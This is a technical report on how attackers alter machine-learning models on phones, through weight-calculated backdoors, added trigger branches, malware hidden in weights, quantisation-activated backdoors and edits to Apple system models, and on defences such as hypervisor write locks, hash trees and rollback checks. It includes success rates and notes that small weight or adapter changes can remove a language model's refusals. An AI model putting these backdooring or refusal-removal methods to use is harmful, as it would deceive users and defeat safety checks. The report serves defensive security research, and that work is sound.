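Suppose that for a marked picture of a stop sign, the layer gives "stop" a score of 9 and "go straight" a score of 2. The method swaps the two scores, does the same for the other marked pictures, and calls the resulting table of scores *Y′*. It then calculates the weights that come closest to producing those scores:

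*W′* = *X*⁺(*Y′* − *b*),

where *X*⁺ is the Moore–Penrose inverse, a standard substitute for dividing by a table of numbers that has no exact inverse. The calculation only requires running the marked pictures through the model once to record *X* and *Y*.

The researchers also needed suitable pictures, so they tested cases where few or none of the original training images were available. In the hardest case, they took pictures from a public collection of 14 million AI-generated images and had the model label them. The results below cover three image classifiers, each trained on four datasets.

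| Original images available | Trigger success | Loss of normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1–89.6% | Up to 12.8 points |
| 10% | 86.6–95.0% | Up to 6.7 points |
| All | 92.6–98.8% | Up to 0.9 points |

An outsider without the developer's data can therefore still install a backdoor, but users may notice that the model has become less accurate.

The researchers then applied the whole process to the 403 apps from Google Play, extracting each model, altering it and rebuilding the app around it. This succeeded in 327 apps (81%), meaning that the app kept working and gave the chosen answer to marked inputs. One of these apps, which helps visually impaired people identify banknotes, recognised a marked 20-euro note as a 5-, 10- or 50-euro note, depending on the version of the method. The fastest version took 49 seconds from start to finish. In a skin cancer app with an encrypted model,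 the altered model labelled marked images of melanoma as harmless conditions such as moles.

The 76 failures occurred either because the app detected that it had been rebuilt or because the model used a decryption routine that the tool didn't recognise. The tool extracted 19 of the 21 encrypted models, so nearly all the failures must have come from apps detecting the rebuild. An attacker who controls the kernel could alter the model without rebuilding the app, so most of these failures are weak evidence of how well an app would withstand a compromised OS.

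TYPHON, which Huang, Yuan and colleagues published in 2026, uses a similar procedure to attack models. According to a survey by Huang and colleagues, it reconstructs an editable copy of a model, calculates harmful weights without training, and writes them into the copy. The changes can degrade the model or install a backdoor, while ordinary inputs still get useful answers. The survey gives no success rates for TYPHON, and the survey's claim that the attack is practical is not independent, because the same researcher led both works. *THEMIS* uses the same two steps, and its results make the claim plausible for image models.

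### Other ways to alter an app's model

A backdoor can also be built into the model's structure. In *DeepPayload* (2021), Li, Hua and colleagues convert a compiled model back into a graph of its operations, add a branch that checks each input for a trigger, and compile the result into a new model. The original weights can stay unchanged, so a check that covers only those weights would not detect the attack, and locking only those weights would not prevent it.

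*Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called BARWM. It changes a model's weights but not its structure, so comparing the structure with the original would not reveal it as it would an added branch. BARWM first converts the model into a form that supports training, then adjusts the weights so that the model responds to a hidden pattern. Image steganography, which conceals information in a picture through changes too small to see, produces a different pattern for each image. This makes the trigger harder to notice, but probably also harder to deliver. A phone's camera can pick up a printed sticker but may not capture such faint changes, in which case the attacker would have to alter the image file itself.

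*MalModel* (2024), by Hua, Wang and colleagues, hides malicious code in a model's weights, so the harm doesn't depend on the model giving wrong answers. The team hid seven samples of malware in seven models, and in a real app the hidden code could download files, read text messages and take screenshots. VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, detected none of the samples. The attack worked on 41% of the apps with on-device models. Because weights are only numbers, the app also needs code that extracts the malware and runs it, so the attacker must control part of the app as well as the model.

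An attack by Ma, Qiu and colleagues instead adds the backdoor before release, which makes it closer to data poisoning. The backdoor is inactive in the full-precision model that a developer might test. It becomes active when the developer converts the weights to 8-bit integers for use on phones, because the attacker has planned for the rounding errors. Developers often build apps on openly published models, so a developer could release such a backdoor unknowingly. Comparing the weights on a phone with the released version would show no difference, because both contain the backdoor.

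### Editing a system model in place

Agyemang and colleagues came closer to what a compromised OS can do, because they changed model files on a running system, a jailbroken virtual device with iOS 26.1, without rebuilding any app. They overwrote four weights (16 bytes) in an Apple model that predicts whether the system should group a user's events together or show the most recent one. The prediction changed for seven of eight test inputs, and the eighth became a tie. In a second model, which predicts whether a user will engage with a widget, they reversed the signs of 64 bytes of weights in the final layer, and every test prediction changed.

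These edits pushed a small model towards one answer, without a backdoor or trigger. This is much easier than giving a model precise hidden behaviour. The researchers loaded the models directly and recorded their predictions, but did not observe any part of iOS acting on a changed prediction.

In the code they inspected, the researchers saw nothing that checked the weights when the system loaded them. The only barrier they observed was the sealed system volume, a read-only area of storage whose signature iOS verifies at start-up. On the jailbroken virtual device, a single command made this volume writable. Restarting the device restored the seal and the original predictions. A jailbreak also weakens other defences, so the absence of a check on this device is only limited evidence about an ordinary iPhone. According to the paper, an attacker with administrator rights on an iPhone that is not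 jailbroken can read every model but cannot make the sealed volume writable. However, Apple delivers some models as later downloads and stores them outside the sealed volume, and the researchers did not test edits to those models.

The Agyemang study also found that all 22 models stored in one of Apple's formats on the iPad were byte-for-byte copies of those on the iPhone. An attacker who finds an effective edit for one device could use it on the other. Eleven of the Apple model files in the study, which are copies of three different models, have a setting that lets the phone retrain them. Permanently locking their weights would prevent retraining, so write protection would need to allow authorised updates.

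### From the researcher's copy to a victim's phone

In most tests on Android apps, researchers rebuild an app with an altered model. To harm other people this way, an attacker has to persuade them to install the rebuilt app, but doesn't need a flaw in their operating system. In their survey, Huang and colleagues similarly consider attacks on stored models relatively practical, because attackers can work on a copy they have installed themselves, and treat access to another user's running model as a much stronger assumption.

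A compromised OS has that stronger access from the start and can change the model in an app the victim already trusts. Write protection is meant for this case. It would not help someone who installed a rebuilt app, because the phone would be protecting a model that had already been altered. That person needs a check that compares the model with the developer's original, such as the hash comparison in MMGuard, and the check must run where the attacker cannot remove it.

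A backdoor also needs its trigger to reach the model. Huang and colleagues regard this as one of the less practical requirements, because users normally control what they photograph or type. An attacker who controls the kernel could insert the trigger, but could also alter the input or the answer directly, and so might not need a backdoor. Modifications that change how a model handles ordinary inputs, such as the edits to Apple's models or the removal of a language model's refusals, do not need a trigger.

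None of these studies measured how often attackers alter models on other people's phones. Scanning an app store shows which models an attacker could copy and modify, and rebuilding an app shows that the modification works. Estimating how common such attacks are would require comparing the models on phones in use with the developers' originals. The survey by Huang and colleagues describes no confirmed case of an attacker changing a model's weights on a victim's phone. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a phone that never checks its weights wouldn't reveal the change, and a change made only in memory disappears when the phone reloads the model.

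## How write protection of weights works, and where its logic can fail

To protect a model from a compromised OS, a layer beneath the kernel blocks writes to the memory that holds the weights, and a trusted program confirms that this memory contains what the developer released. Both are needed because blocking writes would also preserve any changes an attacker had already made, and the check only confirms what the memory contained at the time of checking.

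A typical design uses a hypervisor, which controls the stage-2 and SMMU tables, and a *trusted runtime*, an inference library that runs where the host OS cannot alter it. The trusted runtime can run in a pVM or in TrustZone's secure world.

### From reserving the pages to releasing them

When the user opens an assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B, such a design would go through these steps:

1. The trusted runtime requests memory, and the host OS offers physical pages it can spare. The hypervisor confirms that each page belongs to the host and records its new use.
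2. The hypervisor removes the host's permission to write to those pages from the stage-2 table, and removes every device's permission from the SMMU tables. It also clears old table entries that the processor and the SMMU have cached, because a cached entry would still allow writes.
3. The host reads the model file from storage into ordinary memory, and the trusted runtime copies the weights from there into the locked pages.
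4. The trusted runtime computes a hash of the locked pages, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes. It compares this with the hash in the model's *manifest*, a small file that carries the developer's signature and also gives the model's name and version number.
5. If everything matches, the hypervisor removes the runtime's own permission to write to the weights and lets the NPU read them. Inference begins.
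6. When the host needs the memory back, the runtime and the NPU stop using the pages. The hypervisor then wipes them and restores the host's access.

The host still picks the pages, reads the storage and decides when memory is short. Wu and colleagues describe this as separating permission to manage memory from permission to access it. A malicious host can prevent the model from running by not doing these tasks, but it cannot choose what the locked pages contain.

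The ownership record in step 1 stops the host from using one physical page for two pages of the model. Without it, the host could offer the same physical page as both the first and the thousandth page of the model. If the runtime checked each page as it arrived, the first would pass its check and the thousandth would then overwrite it. The record lets the hypervisor reject the second offer because the physical page no longer belongs to the host.

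On release, the hypervisor must also wait until the NPU has finished before it restores the host's access. Otherwise the host could alter the weights for the rest of that job. The hypervisor needs to wipe the pages first only if the weights are secret. Either way, the next load has to start again from step 1, since the host may have changed anything it has had access to.

### Why the lock has to come before the check

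Suppose the runtime checked the weights in ordinary memory before the hypervisor locked the pages. After the hash matched, the compromised kernel could overwrite a few hundred weights before the lock took effect. The hypervisor would then protect the attacker's weights, and the runtime would still have a record of a successful check. Programmers call this kind of flaw a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

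Shortening the gap between checking the weights and locking them doesn't solve the problem. On the board that Wu and colleagues used, reading an eight-gigabyte file from storage took 3.3 seconds. A runtime that hashed each part on arrival and locked everything at the end would leave the earliest layers writable for about that long after their check. Even a gap of a few microseconds could be enough for an attack, because the host schedules the processor and can pause the runtime during the gap.

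The gap can also appear during copying. If the runtime hashes the host's buffer and then copies it into locked pages, it reads the same memory twice, and the host can change that memory between reads. The runtime therefore has to copy the buffer first and hash the locked copy.

Weights can safely be loaded before the memory is locked, because a check after locking can still find anything the host changed beforehand. In Wang and colleagues' TZ-LLM design, the host's file system loads encrypted weights straight into memory that is still open, which avoids keeping a second copy in a buffer. The secure world then locks that memory before decrypting the weights.

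The protection software must also be checked again if its own protection is ever switched off. FlexServe switches off stage-2 translation when no protected inference is running, which saves time but exposes the part of its monitor that is in ordinary memory. To switch protection back on, the firmware at EL3 restores the stage-2 table and checks that part of the monitor, including the table, against a stored hash. Any weights left in memory in the meantime would also need a new check. Wang and colleagues go further and conclude that a system must clear all protected memory before it turns stage 2 off.

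### Older models with valid signatures

A developer's signature on a model remains valid after the developer releases a better version. Suppose version 3 of the assistant often complies with harmful requests when a user rephrases them, and version 4 fixes this. An attacker who has a copy of version 3 can make the host deliver it to the trusted runtime, where its hash and signature both pass the checks. This is called a *rollback* attack, and it doesn't require changing any weights.

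The runtime can block a rollback to an older model by rejecting any version number below a stored minimum. The developer's signature has to cover the version number, or the attacker could relabel the old model. The runtime also has to keep the minimum where the host cannot reset it. An ordinary file won't work, even if it is encrypted and signed, because the host could restore last month's file together with last month's model. Many phones have a small replay-protected storage area that accepts only authenticated writes and counts them, and the minimum version could go there.

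The runtime should raise the minimum accepted version only after the new model has loaded and passed its check. Otherwise, a failed download would leave the phone with no acceptable model.

A version number also doesn't protect a phone that has never received the newer model. If a compromised OS blocks the update, the runtime keeps accepting version 3 because it cannot distinguish a blocked update from a developer who hasn't released one. An expiry date in the manifest would limit how long the old model is accepted, but it requires a clock that the host cannot set, and an honest user who stays offline would eventually lose the assistant.

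The manifest has to name the model for a similar reason. A developer may sign several models with one key, including small or experimental ones, and without a name in the manifest, the host could substitute one of those for the assistant.

A host can also roll back individual pieces of data, a weakness that Android acknowledges in a pVM's encrypted storage. If a developer signed each page of weights separately, the host could likewise combine genuine pages from versions 3 and 4 into a model that nobody ever released or tested. A single signed hash over the whole model, with its pages in order, prevents this. It also prevents rearranging a model's own blocks, which is how the *Deep-TROJ* attack installs its backdoor.

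### Checking a reloaded page without rereading the model

If a single hash covers the whole model, the runtime must read the entire model to check any page it reloads. This is a problem on a phone that is short of memory, where the host may take back pages that the runtime later needs. Hashing each page separately lets the runtime check only the reloaded pages, but it requires many more hashes.

The weights of Llama 3.1 8B at one byte each take about 7.5 GiB (one GiB is 2^30 bytes). An ordinary page is 4 KiB, or 4,096 bytes, and a common hash such as SHA-256 takes 32 bytes. So there are

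7.5 × 2^30 ÷ 4,096 = 1,966,080 pages,

and their hashes take up

1,966,080 × 32 bytes = 60 MiB.

The list of page hashes is less than 1% of the size of the weights. A pVM could keep the whole list in its own protected memory and check any page with one hash and one comparison. But the secure world may not have room for the list. OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for the secure world, has only 32 megabytes of memory, as Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues report in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025).

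A *hash tree*, also called a Merkle tree, reduces what the runtime must keep to 32 bytes. The developer hashes every page, then repeatedly joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one hash remains. The manifest contains this last hash, called the root. Each level has half as many hashes as the one below, so 1,966,080 pages require about 21 levels (2^21 is 2,097,152).

To check one reloaded page, the runtime first hashes it. At each level of the tree, it then gets the neighbouring hash from the host, combines it with the hash it has just computed and hashes the result, until it reaches the top. The host supplies 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. The runtime doesn't need to trust them, because if the page or any supplied hash is wrong, the final result won't match the root.

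A wider tree reduces the number of steps in each check. A 4 KiB page holds 128 hashes, so a tree that groups hashes by 128 would need 15,360 pages for the hashes of the weights, 120 pages for the level above and one page at the top. Each check then reads three pages of hashes instead of 21 pairs. The runtime can keep the upper two levels in protected memory, where they take up less than half a megabyte.

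Larger blocks may suit language models even better. Inference normally goes through the layers in a fixed order and reads most of the weights each time, so the runtime rarely needs one isolated page. With 2 MiB blocks, there would be only 3,840 hashes, which would take up 120 KiB and not need a tree. However, replacing one missing page would mean rereading and checking its whole block.

Android already uses this kind of check for the software inside a pVM. According to its documentation, memory isolation does not protect stored data, and one solution is dm-verity, which checks storage against a hash tree. An unsigned change to a disk image that the host shares with the pVM causes a read error, so a developer who put weights in such an image would get that error instead of garbage.

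### Why encrypting the weights doesn't replace the check

Encryption alone doesn't reliably reveal changes, and some types let an attacker choose the effect of a change. *Tessera* (Naskar, 2026) proposes hardware that decrypts weights on their way from memory to the NPU, so the readable weights never appear in memory the host can access. The hardware uses AES in counter mode, which combines the weights with a stream of unpredictable bits called the keystream. A ciphertext bit is 1 when the weight bit and the keystream bit differ, and 0 when they match. Decryption repeats this operation, so flipping a ciphertext bit flips the corresponding weight bit.

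Flipping a bit of the ciphertext therefore flips the same bit of the weight. For example, the weight 5 is 00000101 in binary. If the keystream byte is 10110010, the ciphertext is 10110111. An attacker who flips its top bit stores 00110111, which decrypts to 10000101, or −123. The attacker needs to know where the weight is stored, but doesn't need the key. If the attacker also knows the original weights, because the model is public or has leaked, they can set any weight to any value.

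Naskar calls the missing integrity check a "security-critical gap" and mentions attackers who can physically write to the memory chips. But the encrypted weights are in memory shared with the host, so a compromised kernel could presumably alter them in software too.

Naskar outlines a remedy that uses an authentication code for every 64 bytes of weights and a hash tree over the codes. The hardware would raise a fault on any mismatch. *Tessera* leaves this design for later work, and the rest of the architecture has not been built in silicon either. At 16 bytes each, a usual size, the codes would add 1.875 GiB to a 7.5 GiB model, compared with 60 MiB for hashes of whole pages. The finer checks make sense when memory can change at any time, because the hardware then has to check the weights on every read. If a lock reliably prevents writes, one check after each load is enough.

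### Read-only or no access

A stage-2 entry has separate read and write permissions, so the hypervisor can block only the host's writes to the weights (a *read-only policy*) or both its reads and writes (a *no-access policy*).

| Who accesses the weights | Read-only policy | No-access policy |
|---|---|---|
| Host OS | Read | Nothing |
| Trusted runtime | Read; write only while loading | Read; write only while loading |
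| NPU | Read | Read |
| Other devices | Read at most | Nothing |
| What it protects | Integrity | Integrity and confidentiality |

The read-only policy suits public weights. The file can stay unencrypted, so the phone doesn't have to decrypt it and the developer doesn't have to distribute keys. Ordinary apps could use the same copy in memory as the trusted runtime, which would save gigabytes when several apps share one model. Anyone with access to the phone could also compare its weights with the published ones. Companies that want to keep their weights secret need the no-access policy. A phone could apply both policies at once, for example read-only to a public base model and no-access to private additions.

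No published system appears to apply the read-only policy to model weights on phones. *TZ-LLM* and *FlexServe* aim to keep weights secret, so they block all host access. The hardware supports a read-only policy for weights, but the case for it rests on reasoning, because nobody has measured how well it works.

Some hardware memory checks can't enforce a read-only policy. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), a newer extension that Abdollahi and colleagues tested in simulation, adds protected virtual machines called realms. It assigns each piece of physical memory to one of four worlds and allows or refuses each access without distinguishing reads from writes. The host can access only its own world's memory, so it can't read or write weights in realm memory, but the check doesn't stop it from writing to weights in ordinary memory. A read-only policy on a phone with CCA would still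 have to use stage-2 tables.

The CCA experiment also shows another way to ensure that the right weights arrive. Once a realm starts, the hypervisor can no longer add content to its memory. The realm then sends the model's owner an attestation report on its software, and the owner returns the model over an encrypted connection. The host never supplies the weights, so it cannot substitute others. However, downloading a model of several gigabytes for every session would be impractical. If the phone keeps a copy in its storage instead, the realm must check that copy as before.

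### Kernel code as a precedent

Phone makers have long made the kernel's code read-only to protect it from attackers who have broken into the kernel. Samsung's *Real-time Kernel Protection (RKP)* (2016) describes a monitor that runs either in the secure world or in a thin hypervisor, depending on the phone. The kernel can read and execute its code but cannot write to it. According to Samsung's *Real-time Kernel Protection* (2025), the feature is on by default on all devices with the company's Knox security platform.

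The 2016 description lists five rules that the monitor enforces:

- Pages of kernel code are never writable.
- Pages of kernel data are never executable.
- The kernel can read the page tables but not write to them.
- No page of kernel code or page tables has a second mapping, which might carry different permissions.
- Only the kernel's own code can run with kernel privileges.

To change a page table, the kernel must send a request to the monitor, which applies the change only if it breaks none of these rules. The monitor also controls the instructions that set the location of the page tables or turn off address translation. Otherwise, an attacker could bypass the protected tables by switching the processor to a new set.

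Apple has a similar arrangement. Its Secure Page Table Monitor controls page tables on phones with the A15 chip or later, where Apple says it replaces the earlier Page Protection Layer. The monitor is meant to keep page tables secure even when an attacker has compromised the kernel, according to a copy of Apple's kernel documentation on iossec.tech. Apple says another feature, Kernel Integrity Protection, prevents changes to kernel and driver code after the kernel has finished starting.

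Weights are good candidates for the same treatment because, like code, they don't need to change during use. Data that does change is much harder to protect. Samsung's monitor also guards the records that define each program's privileges, and it must check every new value before writing it. Samsung acknowledges that the monitor can't fully prevent an attacker from tricking the kernel into modifying its own data, so the monitor protects only selected records.

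The comparison with kernel protection fails for loading. A phone loads its kernel once, at start-up, when secure boot has just verified it and no attacker has had a chance to interfere, so locking it is enough. An assistant may load its weights many times a day, and any of those loads may happen after an attacker has taken over the kernel. The weights therefore need to be checked after they are locked on each load, and kernel protection doesn't provide that check. Weights also take up far more memory than the kernel's code. Kernel protection is good evidence that phones can enforce read-only memory against their own kernels, but little evidence that they can lock and release gigabytes of it on demand.

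Samsung's experience also supports locking over repeated checking. An earlier feature on its phones checked the kernel at intervals, but the company says this has limited effect against attackers who act between checks and hide their traces.

### Pointing the model at other weights

A compromised kernel can make an app use altered weights without writing to the protected pages. Suppose an ordinary app runs the model, and the first page of weights is in physical page A, which the hypervisor has locked against writes. The kernel copies A to another page, B, and changes a few weights there. It then edits the app's stage-1 page table so that the virtual address that mapped to A maps to B. The app now reads the altered weights from the same virtual address as before. The hypervisor's lock does not prevent this because the kernel never writes to A.

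Substitution works because the attacker avoids the protected page altogether. With the double mapping in Samsung's rules, the attacker instead reaches the protected page through a second address that allows writing. Stage-2 protection already prevents such writes. In pKVM, each physical page has one entry in the host's stage-2 table, and every access by the host goes through that entry regardless of the virtual address.

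One defence is to control the host's stage-1 tables, as Samsung does for kernel memory. The monitor would have to know which addresses in which app belong to the model and reject any change that remapped them. Samsung's kernel does something comparable for privilege records. Before relying on a record, it checks that the record is in protected memory, so that an attacker can't substitute a forged one stored elsewhere. That check is part of the protected kernel code. In an ordinary app, an attacker could modify the code that checked the location of the weights, so that code would need write protection too.

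Locking the weights while an unprotected app runs the model stops an attacker from overwriting them in place, but a kernel-level attacker can easily get around this. The read-only policy therefore still requires a trusted runtime, and the simpler option is to move inference into one with its own page tables. In a pVM, the guest's kernel writes the stage-1 tables and the hypervisor writes the stage-2 tables, so the host controls neither.

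Naskar's design handles substitution by making the keystream depend on the physical address of the data. If an attacker moves encrypted weights to another address, they decrypt to garbage. The attacker can't control the new values, but without a hash check to detect the change, the NPU computes with them anyway.

### Writes that bypass the processor

Stage-2 tables don't restrict DMA, and Wang and colleagues describe two ways to close that gap. Privileged software can intercept every change to the SMMU's configuration and remove the protected pages from the devices' tables. Or it can intercept the commands to each device and check the memory addresses in them. Both methods slow the host and add to the code that must be correct.

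Wu and colleagues chose to control the SMMU. Their monitor makes the SMMU's control registers inaccessible to the host, so any attempt to change them passes through the monitor, which removes protected pages from the active tables. Naskar cautions that such a barrier fails if the firmware misconfigures it, and counts the SMMU among the parts that the protection depends on.

The NPU needs read-only access to the weights and separate pages for its results. Its own page tables need protection too, or the host could redirect it to other weights. Wang and colleagues keep these tables in secure memory, together with the commands for each job.

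Handing the NPU over to the trusted runtime creates another gap between check and use. The secure-world driver in TZ-LLM first cuts off the host's access to the NPU's controls, waits for any running job to finish, and only then lets the NPU access protected memory. If it waited before cutting off the host, the host could start a new job just after the wait ended, and that job would gain access to the weights.

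The host still decides when protected jobs run. It might run a job twice, skip one or run them out of order, and the answer would be wrong even though no weight had been modified. TZ-LLM therefore numbers the jobs and checks each job's number before starting it.

### What else has to be protected

A model's answer depends on more than its weights, so an attacker who cannot modify the weights can still change the answer by modifying whatever else it depends on that is still writable.

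| Item | What a change could do | Does it change in normal use? | Protection it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference code | Ignore the weights or replace the answer | No | Lock, then check against the manifest |
| Computation graph | Skip a layer or add a branch that responds to a trigger | No | Lock, then check |
| Quantisation scales | Enlarge, reverse or erase whole groups of weights | No | Lock, then check |
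| Vocabulary and settings | Turn correct output into different words | Rarely | Lock, then check |
| Adapters | Act as a change to the weights | When someone installs or trains one | Lock, then check each version |
| NPU commands and page tables | Run the wrong operation or fetch other weights | For every job | Only the trusted runtime may write |
| Activations | Alter one step of the calculation | Constantly | Only the trusted runtime and the NPU may write |
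| Attention cache | Alter what the model has retained of the conversation | With every token | Only the trusted runtime and the NPU may write |

Write protection also has to cover the quantisation scales, which are small and easy to overlook. The model multiplies each stored whole number *q* by its group's scale *s* to get the weight, *w* = *s* × *q*. If an attacker changes *s* from 0.004 to −0.004, every weight in the group changes sign, and if *s* becomes zero, so do all the weights. Some formats store the scales beside the weights, where the same lock covers them, but a runtime that copies the scales into a separate buffer has to lock that buffer too.

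An *adapter* is a small set of additional weights that specialises a model for a task without changing the original. In the common form called LoRA, a layer with weights *W* and input *x* computes

*y* = *Wx* + *BAx* = (*W* + *BA*)*x*,

where *A* and *B* are two narrow tables of numbers. The result is the same as if someone had added *BA* to the weights. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an adapter 16 columns wide has 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in *W*. It can still reproduce any change to up to 16 of the layer's weights exactly, because each changed weight takes up only one column of *B* and one row of *A*. In the experiments by Zahran and colleagues, changing five weights was enough to remove most of one model's refusals. Locking *W* while leaving adapters open would thus protect very little.

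A developer can sign the adapters it releases, but not those that the phone trains on its owner's data. For the locally trained ones, the trusted runtime has to compute an authentication code with a key the host cannot read, and keep a version number so that the host cannot restore an older adapter.

Activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer, can't be checked against a hash because they have no fixed correct value. The same is true of the attention cache, where a language model keeps data about every earlier token so that it doesn't have to reprocess them all for each new one. For Llama 3.1 8B at 16-bit precision, the cache takes 128 KiB per token, or 1 GiB for a conversation of 8,192 tokens. Changing the cache affects every later word in the conversation, and the only way to protect it is to control what can write to its memory. The host should not be able to read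 the cache either, because it contains traces of what the user typed. Both *TZ-LLM* and *FlexServe* keep it in protected memory.

FlexServe can also write the cache to storage and reload it later. Encryption keeps the stored conversation private, but the runtime also needs an authentication code to detect changes and a counter to reject older copies. Otherwise, a compromised OS could alter the assistant's record of a conversation without changing the weights.

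## What working prototypes protect, and what they cost

Since 2020, several research groups have built systems that run a whole model in memory the host OS cannot reach. These systems all use the no-access policy, so the barrier that keeps the host from copying the weights also keeps it from overwriting them. But most of the designers aimed to prevent copying, and this influenced what they built and what they tested.

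*Offline Model Guard* (2020), by Bayerl, Frassetto and colleagues, describes an early prototype that recognised spoken keywords on a HiKey 960 development board. It ran inside an enclave (an isolated compartment for one program) that relied on TrustZone to block access by the host OS. The prototype was meant to keep the user's speech private, the model secret and the processing code intact. A keyword recogniser is tiny and runs well enough on the CPU, but a language model needs gigabytes of protected memory and an NPU, and neither is normally available to TrustZone's secure world on phones.

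### Why TrustZone struggles with a language model

Wu and colleagues measured memory allocation times on a NanoPC-T6, a development board with 16 GB of memory, while a test program occupied 8 GB. Allocating another 8 GB took 0.56 seconds for ordinary memory and 6.44 seconds for memory that TrustZone could protect.

The kernel can fill an ordinary memory request with free pages from anywhere, but TrustZone's memory controller protects only a few contiguous ranges. Linux therefore has to clear a range first by copying each occupied page to a free page elsewhere, updating the page tables and releasing the old page. The delay this causes nearly disappears with no background load, but phones are rarely in that state. A OnePlus 12 with 16 GB of memory was using 8.83 GB right after start-up.

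A phone could avoid the delay by reserving the memory permanently, but that would leave less for everything else it runs. When Wu and colleagues reserved 8 GB for the secure world, a PostgreSQL database's throughput on the same board fell from 1,546 to 883 transactions per second. When the secure world instead released the memory after every answer, Llama 3.1 8B took 2.54 times as long to produce its first token.

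Lack of access to the NPU adds even more time, about 28 seconds for a 128-token prompt on this board and more for longer ones. Wang and colleagues measured 164 seconds for 512 tokens on a similar board. Few people would wait nearly three minutes for an assistant to start answering, so a practical design has to let the secure world use the NPU temporarily and then return it to the host.

### TZ-LLM: loading while computing

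Wang and colleagues accept the slow allocation and hide most of the delay by doing other work at the same time. Their system, TZ-LLM, runs the llama.cpp inference library in the secure world of an Orange Pi 5 Plus board, with OpenHarmony, an open-source mobile operating system, as the host. They tested four models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights, all in 8-bit form. They assume the attacker is a curious user or a malicious app that takes over the host OS to steal the model.

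In the simplest TrustZone design, starting Llama-3-8B adds a delay of 11.6 seconds. Preparing the library takes 2.3 seconds, clearing the memory takes up to 4.2, decrypting the weights takes 0.9, and reading the file takes most of the rest. TZ-LLM saves the library's prepared state and reloads it each time, which removes most of the 2.3 seconds. It can then overlap the other steps because a language model uses its layers in a fixed order. While the NPU computes one layer, the CPU can decrypt the next and the storage drive can deliver the one after that.

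Several of these tasks compete for the CPU. TZ-LLM runs the one the model needs soonest and splits long tasks into short pieces so that an urgent one can interrupt them. After an answer, it keeps as many of the early layers in secure memory as the host has room for. It frees memory from the end of the range, so the rest stays contiguous and the next answer can start immediately from the cached layers.

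Because of this overlap, the NPU uses the first layer before the last one has arrived, so a single hash over the whole model can't be completed in time to check the first layer before use. A pipelined system has to check each layer or block before using it, for example with a hash tree.

The NPU's existing driver was too large to move into the secure world. Wang and colleagues estimate it at more than 60,000 lines, including the parts of Linux it depends on. Restarting it at every handover would also take 32 milliseconds, so they split its work between two drivers. The host's driver still manages power, clock speed and the job queue. A new driver of about 1,000 lines in the secure world prepares each protected job's commands, page table and buffers, starts the job, and receives the NPU's signal that the job has finished.

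When the model needs the NPU, the secure driver adds an empty placeholder job to the host's queue. When the placeholder reaches the front, the host hands over the NPU and the secure driver runs the real job. The host never reads or changes the protected job's contents. It then moves on to the next job in the queue, so other apps can use the NPU between protected jobs. In a test with two image-recognition models, sharing the NPU this way slowed them by at most 3.8% more than ordinary sharing with an unprotected language model.

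TZ-LLM depends on the secure world's operating system, which had 17,000 lines of code before Wang and colleagues added about 100. It also depends on the EL3 firmware, the new NPU driver and llama.cpp, with another 1,200 lines for the pipeline. The driver runs without special privileges, so a flaw in it should not expose other programs in the secure world.

### FlexServe: pages the host manages but cannot open

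FlexServe, a system by Wu and colleagues, also runs inference in the secure world, but it does not require contiguous memory. It keeps the weights in ordinary pages that a small monitor at EL2 hides from the host.

When the inference program needs memory, the monitor requests pages from a helper in the host kernel, and the kernel supplies whichever ones are free. After the monitor blocks the host and its devices from accessing those pages, the secure world's operating system maps them into the inference program. Allocating 8 GB this way took 0.57 seconds, about as long as an ordinary request.

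To reclaim memory, the host requests an amount from the monitor, and the inference program chooses which pages to release. It releases weights first, because it can reload them from storage, and saved conversations last, because it must encrypt and store them before wiping the pages. The monitor lets the host continue immediately and finishes this work in the background. If the host accesses a page before it is ready, the access triggers a stage-2 fault and waits. Releasing pages in this order and finishing the work in the background together reduced the delay for reclaiming 128 MB from 74.69 to 2.89 milliseconds.

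FlexServe locked 8 GB of memory in 0.57 seconds and released it in 0.16 seconds, on hardware its designers consider comparable to a modern phone. These timings also matter for preventing tampering, because existing kernel protection never has to lock and release gigabytes on demand. A read-only lock would change the same table entries, so it should take about as long.

FlexServe lets the secure world use the NPU without splitting the driver. The host's own driver operates the NPU, but during protected jobs the monitor confines it to a sandbox with a separate stage-2 table, so the host cannot reach the driver's code, its data or the NPU's control registers. Switching takes 0.21 milliseconds. The driver keeps its state from before the switch, which Wu and colleagues consider harmless because starting a job doesn't depend on earlier ones.

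That argument is stronger for secrecy than for integrity. During protected jobs, the NPU can reach only protected pages, so a malicious driver should be unable to send the weights to the host. But a compromised kernel can write to the driver's code until the sandbox takes over, and Wu and colleagues don't describe any check of the code at that point. An attacker who altered the driver beforehand could presumably make the NPU skip an operation or use the wrong weights. TZ-LLM avoids this problem because its small driver is always in the secure world.

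The monitor has about 4,500 lines of code and the inference program 8,300. FlexServe also depends on the OP-TEE operating system and the EL3 firmware. The inference program is so small partly because it supports only the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The NPU maker's own software is closed and runs models as a black box, so Wu and colleagues built on a community project that had reverse-engineered the NPU.

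They assume an attacker with full kernel privileges, as Wang and colleagues do, but aim to protect integrity as well as secrecy.

### Models inside virtual machines

A protected virtual machine can run ordinary Linux, including the NPU maker's unmodified software. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) took this approach on a board with a Rockchip RK3588S chip, using Android 13's version of the pKVM hypervisor. It extended the hypervisor to assign the NPU to one virtual machine at a time and reset it at each handover. The hypervisor also prevents anything else from accessing the NPU's control registers and the memory the NPU uses.

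The tests covered six small models that classify images, detect objects or process text, in a virtual machine with 512 MB of memory. The results don't show how a protected virtual machine (pVM) would handle an assistant with eight billion weights. The attacker controls the whole host OS and, in the paper's words, "aims to steal the model".

The prototype adds only about 2,200 lines of code to the hypervisor's existing 12,000, but the trusted computing base also includes the operating system inside the virtual machine. Moon and colleagues started from the kernel of Microdroid, Google's small operating system for pVMs, and switched off 471 of its 915 build options. The finished image, with the kernel, libraries and NPU software, was 17.4 MB. As in other pKVM designs, the secure world's software must also be trustworthy.

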